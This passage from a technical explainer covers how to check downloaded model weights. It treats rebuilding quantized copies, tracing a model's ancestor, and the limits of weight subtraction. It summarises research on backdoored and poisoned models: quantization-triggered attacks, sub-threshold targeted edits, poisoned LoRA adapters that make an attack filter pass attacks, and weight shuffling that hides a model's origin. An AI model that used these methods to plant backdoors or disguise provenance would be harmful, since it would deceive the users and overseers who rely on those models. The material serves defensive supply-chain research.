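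Anyone rebuilding the quantized copy needs the uploader's exact calibration file. If the rebuilt copy matches the download, that shows the uploader used this file. But the uploader could have designed the file to steer the rounding, and Liu and Tsai say that rebuilding can't rule this out.

For anyone who can get trustworthy full-precision weights, it is simpler to quantize them than to check a stranger's copy. This removes the need to trust the stranger's quantization or match their settings. The instructions for llama.cpp's *quantize* program recommend GGUF-my-repo, a page on Hugging Face, for people who want to make their own copies. The user still has to trust the quantizing program, since a tampered program could add a backdoor to a clean model.

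Rebuilding is more useful when one person can do it for many others. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of all the inputs. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the quantization and post their results in a public log. Home users could check the log instead of downloading the original, and one honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a false claim.

### When honest rebuilds differ

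A rebuilder who does not know the settings will often produce a file that differs from the suspect, and can easily blame the difference on the wrong cause. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) tested whether 327 quantized models worked and found seven official files that did not. The first version of the study called them defective conversions after comparing them with a chosen distributor's files, without checking that the recipes matched. The study later rebuilt five of the seven and found that none were corrupted.

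Liu and Tsai examined whether the size of the differences could distinguish tampering from ordinary variation. They measured each change against the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the weights in the same tensor. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, turning contraction on or off changed 0.22% of the four-bit weights, with a median change of 1.4% of a standard deviation. An attacker who changes a stored code by one step usually moves the weight by about 27% of a standard deviation, roughly twenty times as much.

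A download can be checked against a rebuilt copy by counting the weights that differ by more than 10% of a standard deviation. Among honest rebuilds of the same model, the proportion ranged from 0.018% to 0.19%, depending on the pair of builds. Someone who doesn't know how the uploader's program was compiled therefore has to tolerate at least 0.19%. With that threshold, the test caught every simulated attack that changed 0.2% or more of the weights at random positions. Smaller attacks could pass as build variation, which in this model left room for about two million edits among 1.1 billion four-bit weights. A second test, which looked for the largest single change, caught attacks that made a few big edits.

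Two million random edits may be of little use to an attacker, who would rather choose which weights to change. Liu and Tsai made a targeted edit to the weights that represent a single word in the model's vocabulary, changing each weight too little to cross the 10% threshold. The altered model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Both tests missed the edit, as did a version of the first test applied to each tensor separately.

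The edit worked on two of the three prompts tried, and changing one answer is much less than planting a backdoor. But it shows that an edit too small for the tests to detect can still change what the model writes. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a more ambitious attack at the same stage, in which the attacker plants a backdoor by choosing which weights to round up or down.

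Exact matching avoids the problem because it needs no threshold. If every honest rebuild gives the same bytes, any edit changes the hash, however small and wherever it is, so the rebuilder doesn't have to know which edits are dangerous. Recording the build settings and turning off contraction help in practice because they remove the ordinary variation in which an attacker could hide an edit.

### Checking only some of the blocks

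A rebuilder could try to save work by recomputing a random sample of blocks. Suppose the file has *N* blocks, an attacker has altered *m* of them, and the rebuilder checks *k*. The chance that the first block checked is an unaltered one is 1 − m/N. For each later block it is no higher, because the rebuilder has already used up some of the unaltered blocks. The chance of missing the tampering altogether is therefore at most (1 − m/N)^k, which is never more than exp(−km/N). This gives a lower limit on *P*, the chance of catching it:

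P ≥ 1 − exp(−km/N)

The 1.1 billion four-bit weights in the Qwen model make up about 4.3 million blocks. If the attacker altered 100 blocks, the rebuilder has to check about 198,000, or 4.6% of the total, for a 99% chance of detection. This follows from setting exp(−km/N), the chance of missing every altered block, to 0.01, which makes km/N about 4.6.

Sampling is much less effective against smaller edits. If the attacker altered one block, the chance of finding it is k/N, so a 99% chance requires checking 99% of the blocks, or nearly 4.3 million. Liu and Tsai's targeted edit changed only one row of the vocabulary matrix, which takes up six blocks in this model. To have a 99% chance of catching an edit of that size, a rebuilder would have to check more than half the file.

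The rebuilder also has to confirm that the source weights for the sampled blocks are genuine. An ordinary hash covers the whole original file, so checking the hash means downloading and reading the whole file anyway. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend rebuilding the whole quantized copy whenever possible.

### Models that turn harmful when someone quantizes them

An exact match shows that the person who quantized the model was honest, but whoever made the full-precision weights can still exploit quantization done by someone else.

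The attack relies on the information that rounding discards. With a scale of 0.02, changing a weight from 0.031 to 0.049 alters the full-precision model but leaves the quantized one unchanged. With enough such changes, an attacker can make the full-precision version of a harmful model behave well while its quantized version stays harmful. Users who test the original find nothing wrong, and the harm appears when an honest volunteer quantizes it.

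*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended them to language models. One target was StarCoder-3b, a coding model with three billion weights. At full precision, the tampered model wrote secure code in 82.6% of test cases, compared with 70.5% for the original, so a user comparing the two would have preferred the tampered one. After standard 8-bit quantization, the tampered model's rate fell to 2.8%.

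GGUF's search for the best scale makes the attack harder, because the attacker can't calculate exactly how far each weight can move. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues found that an approximate range was enough. They prepared versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. Quantizing one version to Q4_K_M reduced its proportion of secure code from 99.9% to 20.0%, and quantizing another raised the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's from 0.6% to 86.9%. A single prepared model could target nine GGUF formats at once, so switching between those formats would not protect the user.

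The attack may take some skill to reproduce. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a model with half a billion weights and did not get a working attack, though they describe this as a preliminary run. A newer attack, from *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026), uses a few very large weights to force others in the same block to round to zero. It worked on several popular quantization methods that earlier attacks had failed to compromise.

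Rebuilding can't detect source weights that were prepared to become harmful when quantized. A volunteer's quantized copy is the correct result of quantizing those weights, so the rebuilder gets the same harmful file and the hashes match. Users who quantize the weights themselves also get a harmful version.

Egashira and colleagues advise users to test the quantized model itself before relying on it. Such testing has a fair chance of exposing a model that inserts a brand name into most of its answers. It is less likely to work if the attacker has combined quantization with an ordinary trigger, as *Qu-ANTI-zation* did for images, so that the quantized model misbehaves only on particular inputs.

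Another defence is to add small random numbers to the weights before quantizing. The attacker has kept each weight within a particular range, and the noise pushes some weights outside it. In tests on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the quantized model's secure-code rate from 18.5% to 97.5%. Noise a tenth as large raised it only to 32.6%, while noise ten times as large destroyed most of the model's ability to program. *Mind the Gap* found that the best noise level varies from model to model. A user who doesn't know what the attack does can't easily tell whether the chosen level has stopped it.

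Later defences choose the changes more carefully. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, traced the attacks on image classifiers mainly to the practice of rounding each weight to the nearest permitted value. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, move each weight a little in the opposite direction from its rounding error before quantizing:

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

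Q(W) is the weights after ordinary quantization, and α controls the size of the correction. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.031 normally rounds to 0.04, an error of 0.009. If α is 0.3, the method first lowers the weight to 0.0283, which then rounds to 0.02. A weight of 0.035 is farther from the rounding boundary at 0.03, so it still rounds to 0.04 after the correction. The method therefore mostly changes the rounded values of weights close to a rounding boundary.

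Seo, Park and Park (2026) compared several of these defences in *ReQOR*. The method of Yang and colleagues suppressed most of the older attacks but lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 5 to 11 percentage points. The newer attack with very large weights defeated most of the defences. It succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 66% with the method of Yang and colleagues, and 59% with random noise.

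Seo and colleagues' own method reduced this to 0.3%. It runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and compares each layer's output with what the full-precision layer would have produced from the same input. It then adds a correction for the main differences. The full correction increased the models' average size in memory from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes. A compact version added only about 3%, but the newer attack still succeeded 7% of the time. The main tests used 8-bit and 4-bit formats other than GGUF. Nobody has yet tested the method against an attacker who prepares the model to evade it.

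Defences that change the rounding also conflict with exact matching. A volunteer who uses one publishes a file that differs from the standard result, and a rebuilder who doesn't know about the defence could mistake the difference for tampering. The volunteer would have to include the defence and its settings in the recipe.

All of these repairs assume that the full-precision model behaves well and try to make the quantized copy match it. Yang and colleagues say their repair is not meant for backdoors that already work at full precision.

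## Identifying the model it was made from

To see what a fine-tuner changed, a user must subtract the weights of the ancestor, the model the suspect was made from, from the suspect's weights. This only works with the right ancestor. Subtracting an unrelated model of the same shape leaves a difference larger overall than either model's weights. Subtracting a sibling, another fine-tune of the same ancestor, mixes the changes two people made. A signed provenance record would name the ancestor, but most uploads have, at best, a label the uploader typed in.

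### Missing and false labels

Hugging Face has a field called base_model where uploaders can name a model's ancestor. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that it is optional and unverified. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found it filled in for 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. Some fields are blank because the model was trained from scratch and has no ancestor to name. Some uploaders describe the ancestor in the text on the model's page instead, but according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* only 67% of models have such a page.

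*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a survey of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical field missing or wrong. That figure includes fields unrelated to ancestry, and none of these studies shows how often a model's stated ancestor is false.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Ghost in the Transformer* that some developers claim to have trained a model from scratch when they fine-tuned a public one. In June 2024, people discovered that a project called Llama3-V was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Those developers wanted credit or hoped to avoid a licence's terms. An attacker would have a different reason to lie, since a false label leads investigators to subtract the wrong model.

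### Comparing shapes, then weights

The quickest check is to compare the model's number of layers, matrix sizes and vocabulary size with those of its supposed ancestor. These are listed in the configuration file or, for a GGUF file, in the tensor table. If they differ, the downloaded model isn't an ordinary fine-tune of that ancestor. A match is weak evidence, because developers copy each other's designs. For *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which came from six separately trained ancestors.

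If the shapes match, the user can compare the weights themselves. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers, *a* and *b*:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights so little that the score stays near 1.

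Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, calculates this from a sample, so it downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with seven billion weights. It also reads GGUF files. A four-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool combines the cosine with three other measures into a probability of descent. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models whose ancestors the publishers had documented, with eight candidate ancestors for each. It ranked the right ancestor first every time. It also scored 107 unrelated pairs, and the highest score was 0.66, well below the 0.90 needed for a match. The test was small, and zero errors in 107 pairs is compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 3% at the 95% confidence level.

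### Why rearranged weights look different

Direct comparison works only if each weight is in the same place in both files. Anyone can rearrange the weights in ways that don't change what the model does.

Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's value by its outgoing weight and adds the two results. Now swap the units:

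| | Into unit 1 | Into unit 2 | Out of unit 1 | Out of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Swapped | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

For an input of 1, the original's units have the values 2 and 0, so the output is 2 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 8. The swapped network calculates 0 × 3 + 2 × 4, which is also 8. For an input of −1, both networks output 3. The outputs agree for every input because the swapped network adds the same two numbers in the opposite order.

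The two networks do exactly the same thing, but subtracting the original's weights from the swapped network's gives −3, 3, −1 and 1, as if somebody had changed every weight. The cosine similarity between their weights is 20/30, or 0.67.

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 feed-forward hidden units in each of its 32 layers, and shuffling them takes no training. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested four kinds of shuffle on that model and on Qwen2.5-7B. The score from direct weight comparison dropped clearly, especially when the shuffle reordered the numbers that pass between layers.

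Rearrangement can also happen without tampering. The standard program for converting models to GGUF reorders some rows of the attention matrices in Llama-type models, and modelDNA has to undo this before comparing models. Anyone computing the difference between two models' weights has to do the same for the result to be meaningful.

### Tests that give a p-value

A similarity score also needs a baseline. In July 2025, an anonymous group measured how the spread of the attention weights varied from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two patterns. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before anyone showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

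Zhu and colleagues get a baseline from the same shuffling that defeats direct comparison. They test the hypothesis that two models started from separately chosen random weights. Random starting weights put the hidden units in no particular order, and ordinary training treats every position alike. If the models are unrelated, then, the real order of units in one model should resemble the other model no more than a shuffled order does. The test makes *T* shuffled copies of one model and counts how many are at least as similar to the other model as the unshuffled version is:

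p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. If the user calls two models related whenever p is 0.01 or less, the test wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs.

A faster version of the test pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, most units pair with the unit in the same position, such as unit 1 with unit 1. The test calculates how likely a pairing this orderly would be by chance.

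The 21 Llama-type models formed 210 pairs, 69 of which were related. The fast test gave every related pair a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but was trained on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

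An uploader can hide the real ancestor from both versions by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The guarantee against false matches still holds, so shuffling can't make an unrelated model look like an ancestor.

To deal with shuffling, Zhu and colleagues use the fact that each hidden unit in a Llama-type model has two sets of incoming weights, whose results the model multiplies together. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both sets, or the model's answers will change. The test runs the same text through both models and pairs up their units twice, once using each set. If someone has swapped units 1 and 2 of a related model, both pairings will show the same swap. In unrelated models, the two pairings agree only by chance.

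This test also gave every related pair a value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while the values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values for unrelated models should be. To imitate someone determined to hide a model's origin, the researchers then replaced a layer's hidden units with new ones trained from scratch to do the same job. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test still matched the replacement layer to the ancestor's every time. However, they have no proof that the result is an exact p-value or that no other disguise would work.

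### Fingerprints that ignore the order

Another approach is to compare only quantities that rearrangement can't change. In the two-unit network, one such quantity is found by multiplying each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adding the results. The original gives 2 × 4 + (−1) × 3 = 5, and the swapped network gives (−1) × 3 + 2 × 4 = 5. The sum also stays the same if somebody disguises the network by doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing one.

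In a full-size model, multiplying two matrices also sums over the units, so the order of the units doesn't affect the result. HuRef, a fingerprint from 2024, compares such products by cosine similarity. Wang and colleagues use the products' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested HuRef and REEF on 48 modified models from six families, and both methods identified the right ancestor for all of them. HuRef compares the models' weights, while REEF compares their internal activity on the same text. But Zhu and colleagues found other ways of transforming the weights that make HuRef fail without changing the model's answers. Their own matching test still worked after these transformations.

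Running both comparisons can reveal an attempt to disguise where a model came from. If two models look unrelated when compared directly but match on the products, somebody has probably rearranged the weights. Fine-tuning doesn't rearrange weights, so unless a file conversion explains it, the user has good reason to suspect the uploader.

### Comparing what the models write

Some tests don't look at the weights at all, so they also work when the two models have different shapes, or when the suspected ancestor is available only through an online service. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same random prompts and compare the first token of each answer. If the models agree on *m* of *T* prompts, their similarity is

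μ = m / T

Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the test measures how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. The candidate counts as a match only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more often than with any control.

With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the true descendants among more than 600 models with up to four billion weights, and 90–95% of the matches it declared were correct. With more prompts, it found more descendants but also declared more false matches, because it began to pick up weaker resemblances between unrelated models. When the test used only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of its declared matches were correct on the more varied of the two benchmarks.

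In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the test on their own collection of 176 language models. The test missed 14 of 160 true descendants and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

Models trained on the same data are the hardest to tell apart. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) compared a Pythia research model with its own fine-tune and with a separately trained model from a sibling project. The Pythia model agreed with the separately trained model on 79.8% of prompts and with its own fine-tune on only 77.1%.

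An uploader who knows about the test could also train the model to answer differently. Nikolić and colleagues do not study this evasion, and *Stemma* (2026), a newer test of this kind, assumes nobody attempts it.

### Working out which model came first

All the tests so far can show that two models are related, but not whether one descends from the other or both descend from a third. The user needs to know which, because subtracting a sibling's weights gives a misleading result.

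*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes MoTHer, a method that reconstructs whole family trees of models. It links models whose weights are close together, then uses the number of extreme weights to decide which of two linked models is older. The researchers tried it on five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion whose history was public. It got every link right except one, making version 1.4 a descendant of version 1.3 when the two are siblings.

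MoTHer did much worse on a larger collection of language models. Li and colleagues grouped their 176 models into 16 families, and MoTHer identified the original ancestor in only three. Given a parent and child, it picked the parent 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Li and colleagues' own method uses a third model from the same family to tell which of two models is the parent. Suppose that fine-tuning moves one child one step east of the parent and another child one step north. From the parent, the two children lie at right angles, so the cosine of the angle is 0. From the eastern child, the parent lies to the west and the other child to the north-west. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is therefore the parent.

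This works in practice because separate fine-tunes tend to move the weights in nearly unrelated directions. The average cosine between directions was 0.02 when measured from the parents and 0.55 when measured from the children. With one witness, the method picked the parent correctly 95.3% of the time, and a variant of it found the original ancestor in all 16 families. In a test on three families, it still found every original ancestor with all the models quantized to eight bits.

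Li and colleagues checked the method's answers against the ancestry labels on Hugging Face, so any false labels would have distorted the scores. The method also becomes less reliable when the child has changed much less than the witness, which could easily happen if an attacker makes a small edit to a popular model. The researchers did not test it against deliberate tampering.

### Merged, pruned and distilled models

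A merged model has several parents, so no single subtraction is right. Bin Adil and Aamir try to recover the recipe. Most merging methods give each new weight a value close to a weighted average of the parents' weights:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … , with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

Here *y* is the merged model, each *x* is a parent, and each α is that parent's share. The parents are usually fine-tunes of one ancestor, so their weights are almost identical and their shares are hard to tell apart. Subtracting the ancestor's weights from every model first leaves only the changes from fine-tuning, which are different enough to separate.

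Monarch-7B's creator had published its parents' shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it can only assign shares to the candidate parents the user lists. When the researchers left the true parent of a related model off the list, the method assigned a share of 0.44 to one of that model's grandparents.

Pruning removes layers or hidden units, so the model's shapes no longer match the original's. Adding layers causes the same problem. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers and was made from a 32-layer model, and modelDNA reported no match for it. A "no match" result may therefore mean only that the tool could not line up the two files. Zhu and colleagues' matching test avoids this problem by comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other. It traced the layers of Llama 3.2 3B to particular layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had said it pruned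 to make the smaller model.

Distillation trains a new model to imitate another model's answers. It copies no weights, so weight tests show the two models as unrelated. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports a weight fingerprint that separated distilled models from fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants. "Unrelated" is the right result when the goal is to subtract the original's weights, because a distilled model that started from random weights has no ancestor to subtract. The distilled model could still have learned something harmful from the model it imitated.

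A user who doesn't know the ancestor must also decide which candidates to test. modelDNA's database covers 37 well-known models, which is enough to trace many popular fine-tunes but not a model derived from an obscure ancestor. Casper and colleagues estimate that charting all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons.

### A match shows descent, not safety

A match shows the user which model to subtract. It doesn't rule out harmful additions, because clean and backdoored fine-tunes can both be made from the same model.

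A high similarity score doesn't rule out tampering. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, an ordinary fine-tune, has a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with Llama 2, high enough that modelDNA misclassified it as a quantized copy. If the two models' weight vectors have the same length, that score means the difference between them is about 2% of that length. That difference contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, and one that small could also contain a backdoor. In four-bit files, rounding alone lowers the score about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the score can't show whether anyone trained the model further. Comparing answers to random prompts is no better at finding a backdoor, because the prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

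The ancestor may not be clean either. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces vulnerable models to the fine-tunes that people build on them. It relies on base_model tags, so it misses fine-tunes whose uploaders left the tag blank. If the ancestor already had a backdoor and fine-tuning didn't change the weights that produce it, subtracting one file from the other won't reveal the backdoor, because those weights are the same in both.

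## Why subtracting the ancestor does not isolate tampering

Suppose the user has found the right ancestor and its weights line up with the suspect's. Subtracting one file from the other then gives the exact change to every weight. But the user sees only the total change, which combines ordinary training with any tampering:

ΔW = T + B

T is the change from ordinary training, and B is the change from tampering, which is zero if nobody tampered with the model. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) divides the difference into the same two parts to describe a fine-tuner who slips poisoned examples into the training data. For a quantized copy, the difference has a third part, the rounding error, and Yang and colleagues point out that it can also contain a backdoor.

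### One difference, several explanations

Here are three weights from a model that a hospital's programmer has fine-tuned to write discharge letters:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Suspect | 0.52 | −0.23 | 0.14 |
| Difference | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

The programmer may have trained the model only on letters, which would explain the whole difference. Or the programmer may have used a lower learning rate (smaller training steps), so that the letters changed the weights by only 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01. Training on some general conversations, to keep the model good at chatting, could then have added 0.01, −0.01 and 0.03. Neither explanation involves tampering, and both give the same total. A backdoor that added 0.01, −0.01 and 0.03 in place of the general conversations would give that total too.

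Looking at more weights doesn't help, because each weight gives one equation with two unknowns, the change from training (B) and the change from tampering (T). Nine billion weights give nine billion equations with eighteen billion unknowns. For any B a user proposes, some T accounts for the rest of the difference. The tampering can even be larger than the visible difference if it lowered a weight that training had raised.

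To separate the two parts, the user needs to learn one of them from another source. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, calculate B by subtracting a clean fine-tune from a backdoored fine-tune for the same task. When they added increasing amounts of B to a clean image-recognition model, the attack success rate rose sharply while accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same, which shows that B carried the backdoor in the models they tested. They caution that they assume such changes simply add up, and that they have not tested the approach on language models. They could calculate B only because they had trained both models, and someone who downloads a stranger's model has no clean fine-tune for the same task to subtract.

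Someone who already knows the trigger can estimate B another way, but the user is usually still trying to find the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes training the suspect further on images that contain the trigger and using the resulting change in its weights as the estimate. Subtracting that change from the suspect's weights removes the backdoor.

### Why the ordinary part is hard to predict

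A user might try to work out T by repeating the fine-tuning without tampering, but uploaders often leave out the training data, the order of the examples or the learning rate. Even with every training detail, different hardware can produce different weights.

Pawlak and colleagues measured how much honest fine-tunes vary. They compared models fine-tuned from the same ancestor for the same image task, which differed in details such as the random seed. The cosine similarity between their weight differences averaged only 0.54 to 0.56. If two weight differences have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.55, subtracting one from the other leaves a remainder whose length, relative to either, is

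√(2 − 2 × 0.55) ≈ 0.95

A user who subtracted one honest fine-tune from another would therefore have an unexplained remainder almost as large as the original difference. For fine-tunes on different tasks, the cosine was close to 0, so the remainder would be about 1.4 times as large as either difference.

The training method also affects T. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the ancestor's weights unchanged and learns a correction for each chosen matrix, stored as two thin matrices that are multiplied together. Their width is called the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter stores 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If somebody has merged several models, T combines several people's changes, each scaled by its model's share of the merge.

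Many uploaders publish the adapter as a separate file, which gives the user ΔW without any subtraction, but this doesn't isolate tampering either. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters for a security filter that labels prompts as attacks or harmless. Adding 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones planted a backdoor. Whenever the trigger phrase came first, the filter labelled every attack in the test as harmless, but it was still about 96% accurate on ordinary prompts. Anyone who downloaded that adapter would have the exact weight difference but no way to tell which part of it came from the poisoned examples.

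### When the two files can't be subtracted

Subtraction requires each weight in one file to have a counterpart in the other. Fine-tuners sometimes add tokens to the vocabulary, such as markers for the sections of a hospital letter. The vocabulary matrix has one row per token, so if the ancestor has 32,000 rows and the suspect has 32,010, ten rows have no counterpart. The user can still subtract the other rows if their tokens have kept the same row numbers. If the fine-tuner replaced the tokenizer, row 500 might stand for "blood" in one model and "table" in the other, and the difference between the two rows would be meaningless.

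Changing the size of the layers causes a bigger problem, because the matrices then have different shapes and cannot be subtracted. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compare methods for finding backdoors in fine-tuned models, and they assume that both models have exactly the same architecture.

### Size is a poor guide

An unusually large difference is not reliable evidence of tampering, because ordinary fine-tunes vary greatly in size. In the small language models studied in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a clean fine-tune moved the weights by 0.06 to 0.11% of their norm, or overall length. For Nous-Hermes, the Llama 2 fine-tune, the change was about 2%. The learning rate alone can make a clean fine-tune's difference larger or smaller.

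Looking at which tokens the changes affect most can also mislead. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acted on it. The scores for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same ancestor correlated at 0.78, so much of the pattern came from the ancestor and would appear in any fine-tune of it. A user who saw an odd word at the top of the list could easily mistake it for a trigger.

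Tampering also does not necessarily stand out as a small cluster of changed weights. Pawlak and colleagues measured how concentrated the changes were on a scale from 0 to 1, where values near 1 mean that a few weights account for most of the change. Both the ordinary changes and the backdoor changes scored between 0.32 and 0.33. Some of the spread in the backdoor changes may be ordinary variation between training runs, but a user would have to deal with that variation too.

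Lelle also measured how much the size of the change varies across the adapter's matrices. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, this separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. For one with 7 billion, a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 65% of the time (an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing). This figure is imprecise because the test on this model included only four clean adapters. In the larger model, the random seed affected the weights more than the poisoned examples did.

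The measure also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The adapter's configuration file lists the rank, so a user could set a separate threshold for each rank, but they would have to train a new set of clean adapters for each combination of ancestor and rank.

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2019. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a detector that learned to recognise backdoors from the weights of many models already labelled clean or poisoned. Subtracting a reference model's weights first raised the detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one round of tests on object detection. In another round,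 the AUC was 0.52 with subtraction and 0.55 without, both close to chance. The best competing method scored 0.93 in that round, so the backdoors were detectable.

Even the successful round doesn't show that subtraction alone is enough, because the detector learned what tampering looked like from labelled examples. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when reference sets are available, and much less well on large, complex ones.

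### A backdoor that left the histogram unchanged

Researchers have known for years that a tampered model's weights can look normal. In 2019, Ji, Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor in VGG16, a widely used image-recognition model (*Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*). They trained the model together with a second network that turned any target picture into a small patch. With the patch placed on another photo, the tampered model was meant to respond as it would to the target picture. For example, a patch made from a picture of a guinea pig could make the model label a bird as a guinea pig.

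The tampered model recognised 72.38% of ordinary images, compared with 73.37% for the original. The patch produced the intended label, one of a thousand, 50.27% of the time. When the researchers reused most of the network to recognise flowers and trained a new final classifier, the patch still produced the intended label 38.15% of the time, compared with 3.14% on a clean model.

Ji and colleagues compared the two versions of VGG16 using histograms, which count how many weights fall within each range of values. The histograms were almost the same in every layer, as they would be after any fine-tune that moves the weights only slightly. A histogram also doesn't show where each weight is in the network. The weights 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10 have the same histogram as 0.10, 0.50 and −0.20, but a network that uses them in a different order can give different answers.

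Histogram-based detectors have since had mixed results. In TrojAI, a detector trained on the histograms of many labelled models had AUCs from 0.67 to 0.98, depending on the task. Reese and colleagues warn that pruning and quantization can change the distribution of weights in ways that resemble a backdoor or hide one.

### A backdoor in the layer people usually retrain

Tampering confined to a model's last layer can look like honest fine-tuning, because some fine-tuners change only that layer. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) describes a hypothetical attacker who downloads a public face-recognition model, alters its last layer and uploads the result as a fine-tuned version.

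Zehavi and colleagues attacked FaceNet, which turns each photo into a list of 512 numbers. Each list defines a direction, and the system matches two photos as the same person if their directions are close. They edited the last layer to erase the direction typical of one person's photos. What remained of each list pointed in scattered directions, so the system no longer matched that person's photos with each other. The edit required some photos of the person but no training.

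In tests that targeted ten celebrities one at a time, the edited system failed to match two photos of the targeted celebrity between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time. Its accuracy on other people, 99.35% before the edit, never fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. Users could trigger the backdoor without knowing it, because any natural photo of the targeted person was enough.

Zehavi and colleagues also found a way to detect the edit. Erasing a direction reduces the rank of the last layer's matrix (the number of independent directions it can produce), which ordinary training rarely does. They then described a version of the attack that restores the rank without restoring the erased information.

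A user with the exact ancestor could look for another sign. If *x* is the erased direction, written as a column of length 1, the edit changes the last matrix by

ΔW = −x(xᵀW)

This difference has rank 1, whereas ordinary retraining would usually change the layer in many directions. But some edits that people make openly also produce a rank-1 difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an abliterated model as one from which somebody has removed the "refusal direction", so a user should expect a rank-1 difference in a model advertised as abliterated. The user would still have to work out what the removed direction represented.

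### When the difference does settle something

The equation is much easier to solve when the uploader's claims limit what T can be. If the uploader says the file is an exact copy of the ancestor, T is zero and any difference contradicts the claim. Comparing hashes would also reveal the mismatch, but subtraction shows which matrices changed and by how much.

If the uploader claims to have frozen a layer, or left it out of the training, any change in that layer contradicts the claim, as with layer-by-layer hashes. A change of 0.0001 in such a layer is therefore more informative than a change of 0.02 in a trained one. If the uploader says that a rank-16 adapter produced all the changes, the difference in each matrix should have a rank of at most 16, apart from small rounding errors. A much higher rank means that something else also changed the weights.

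An unexplained change may be innocent, since the uploader may have started from a slightly different release of the ancestor or converted the weights to another number format. The user can still ask the uploader about that specific change, and reject the file if the uploader doesn't explain it.

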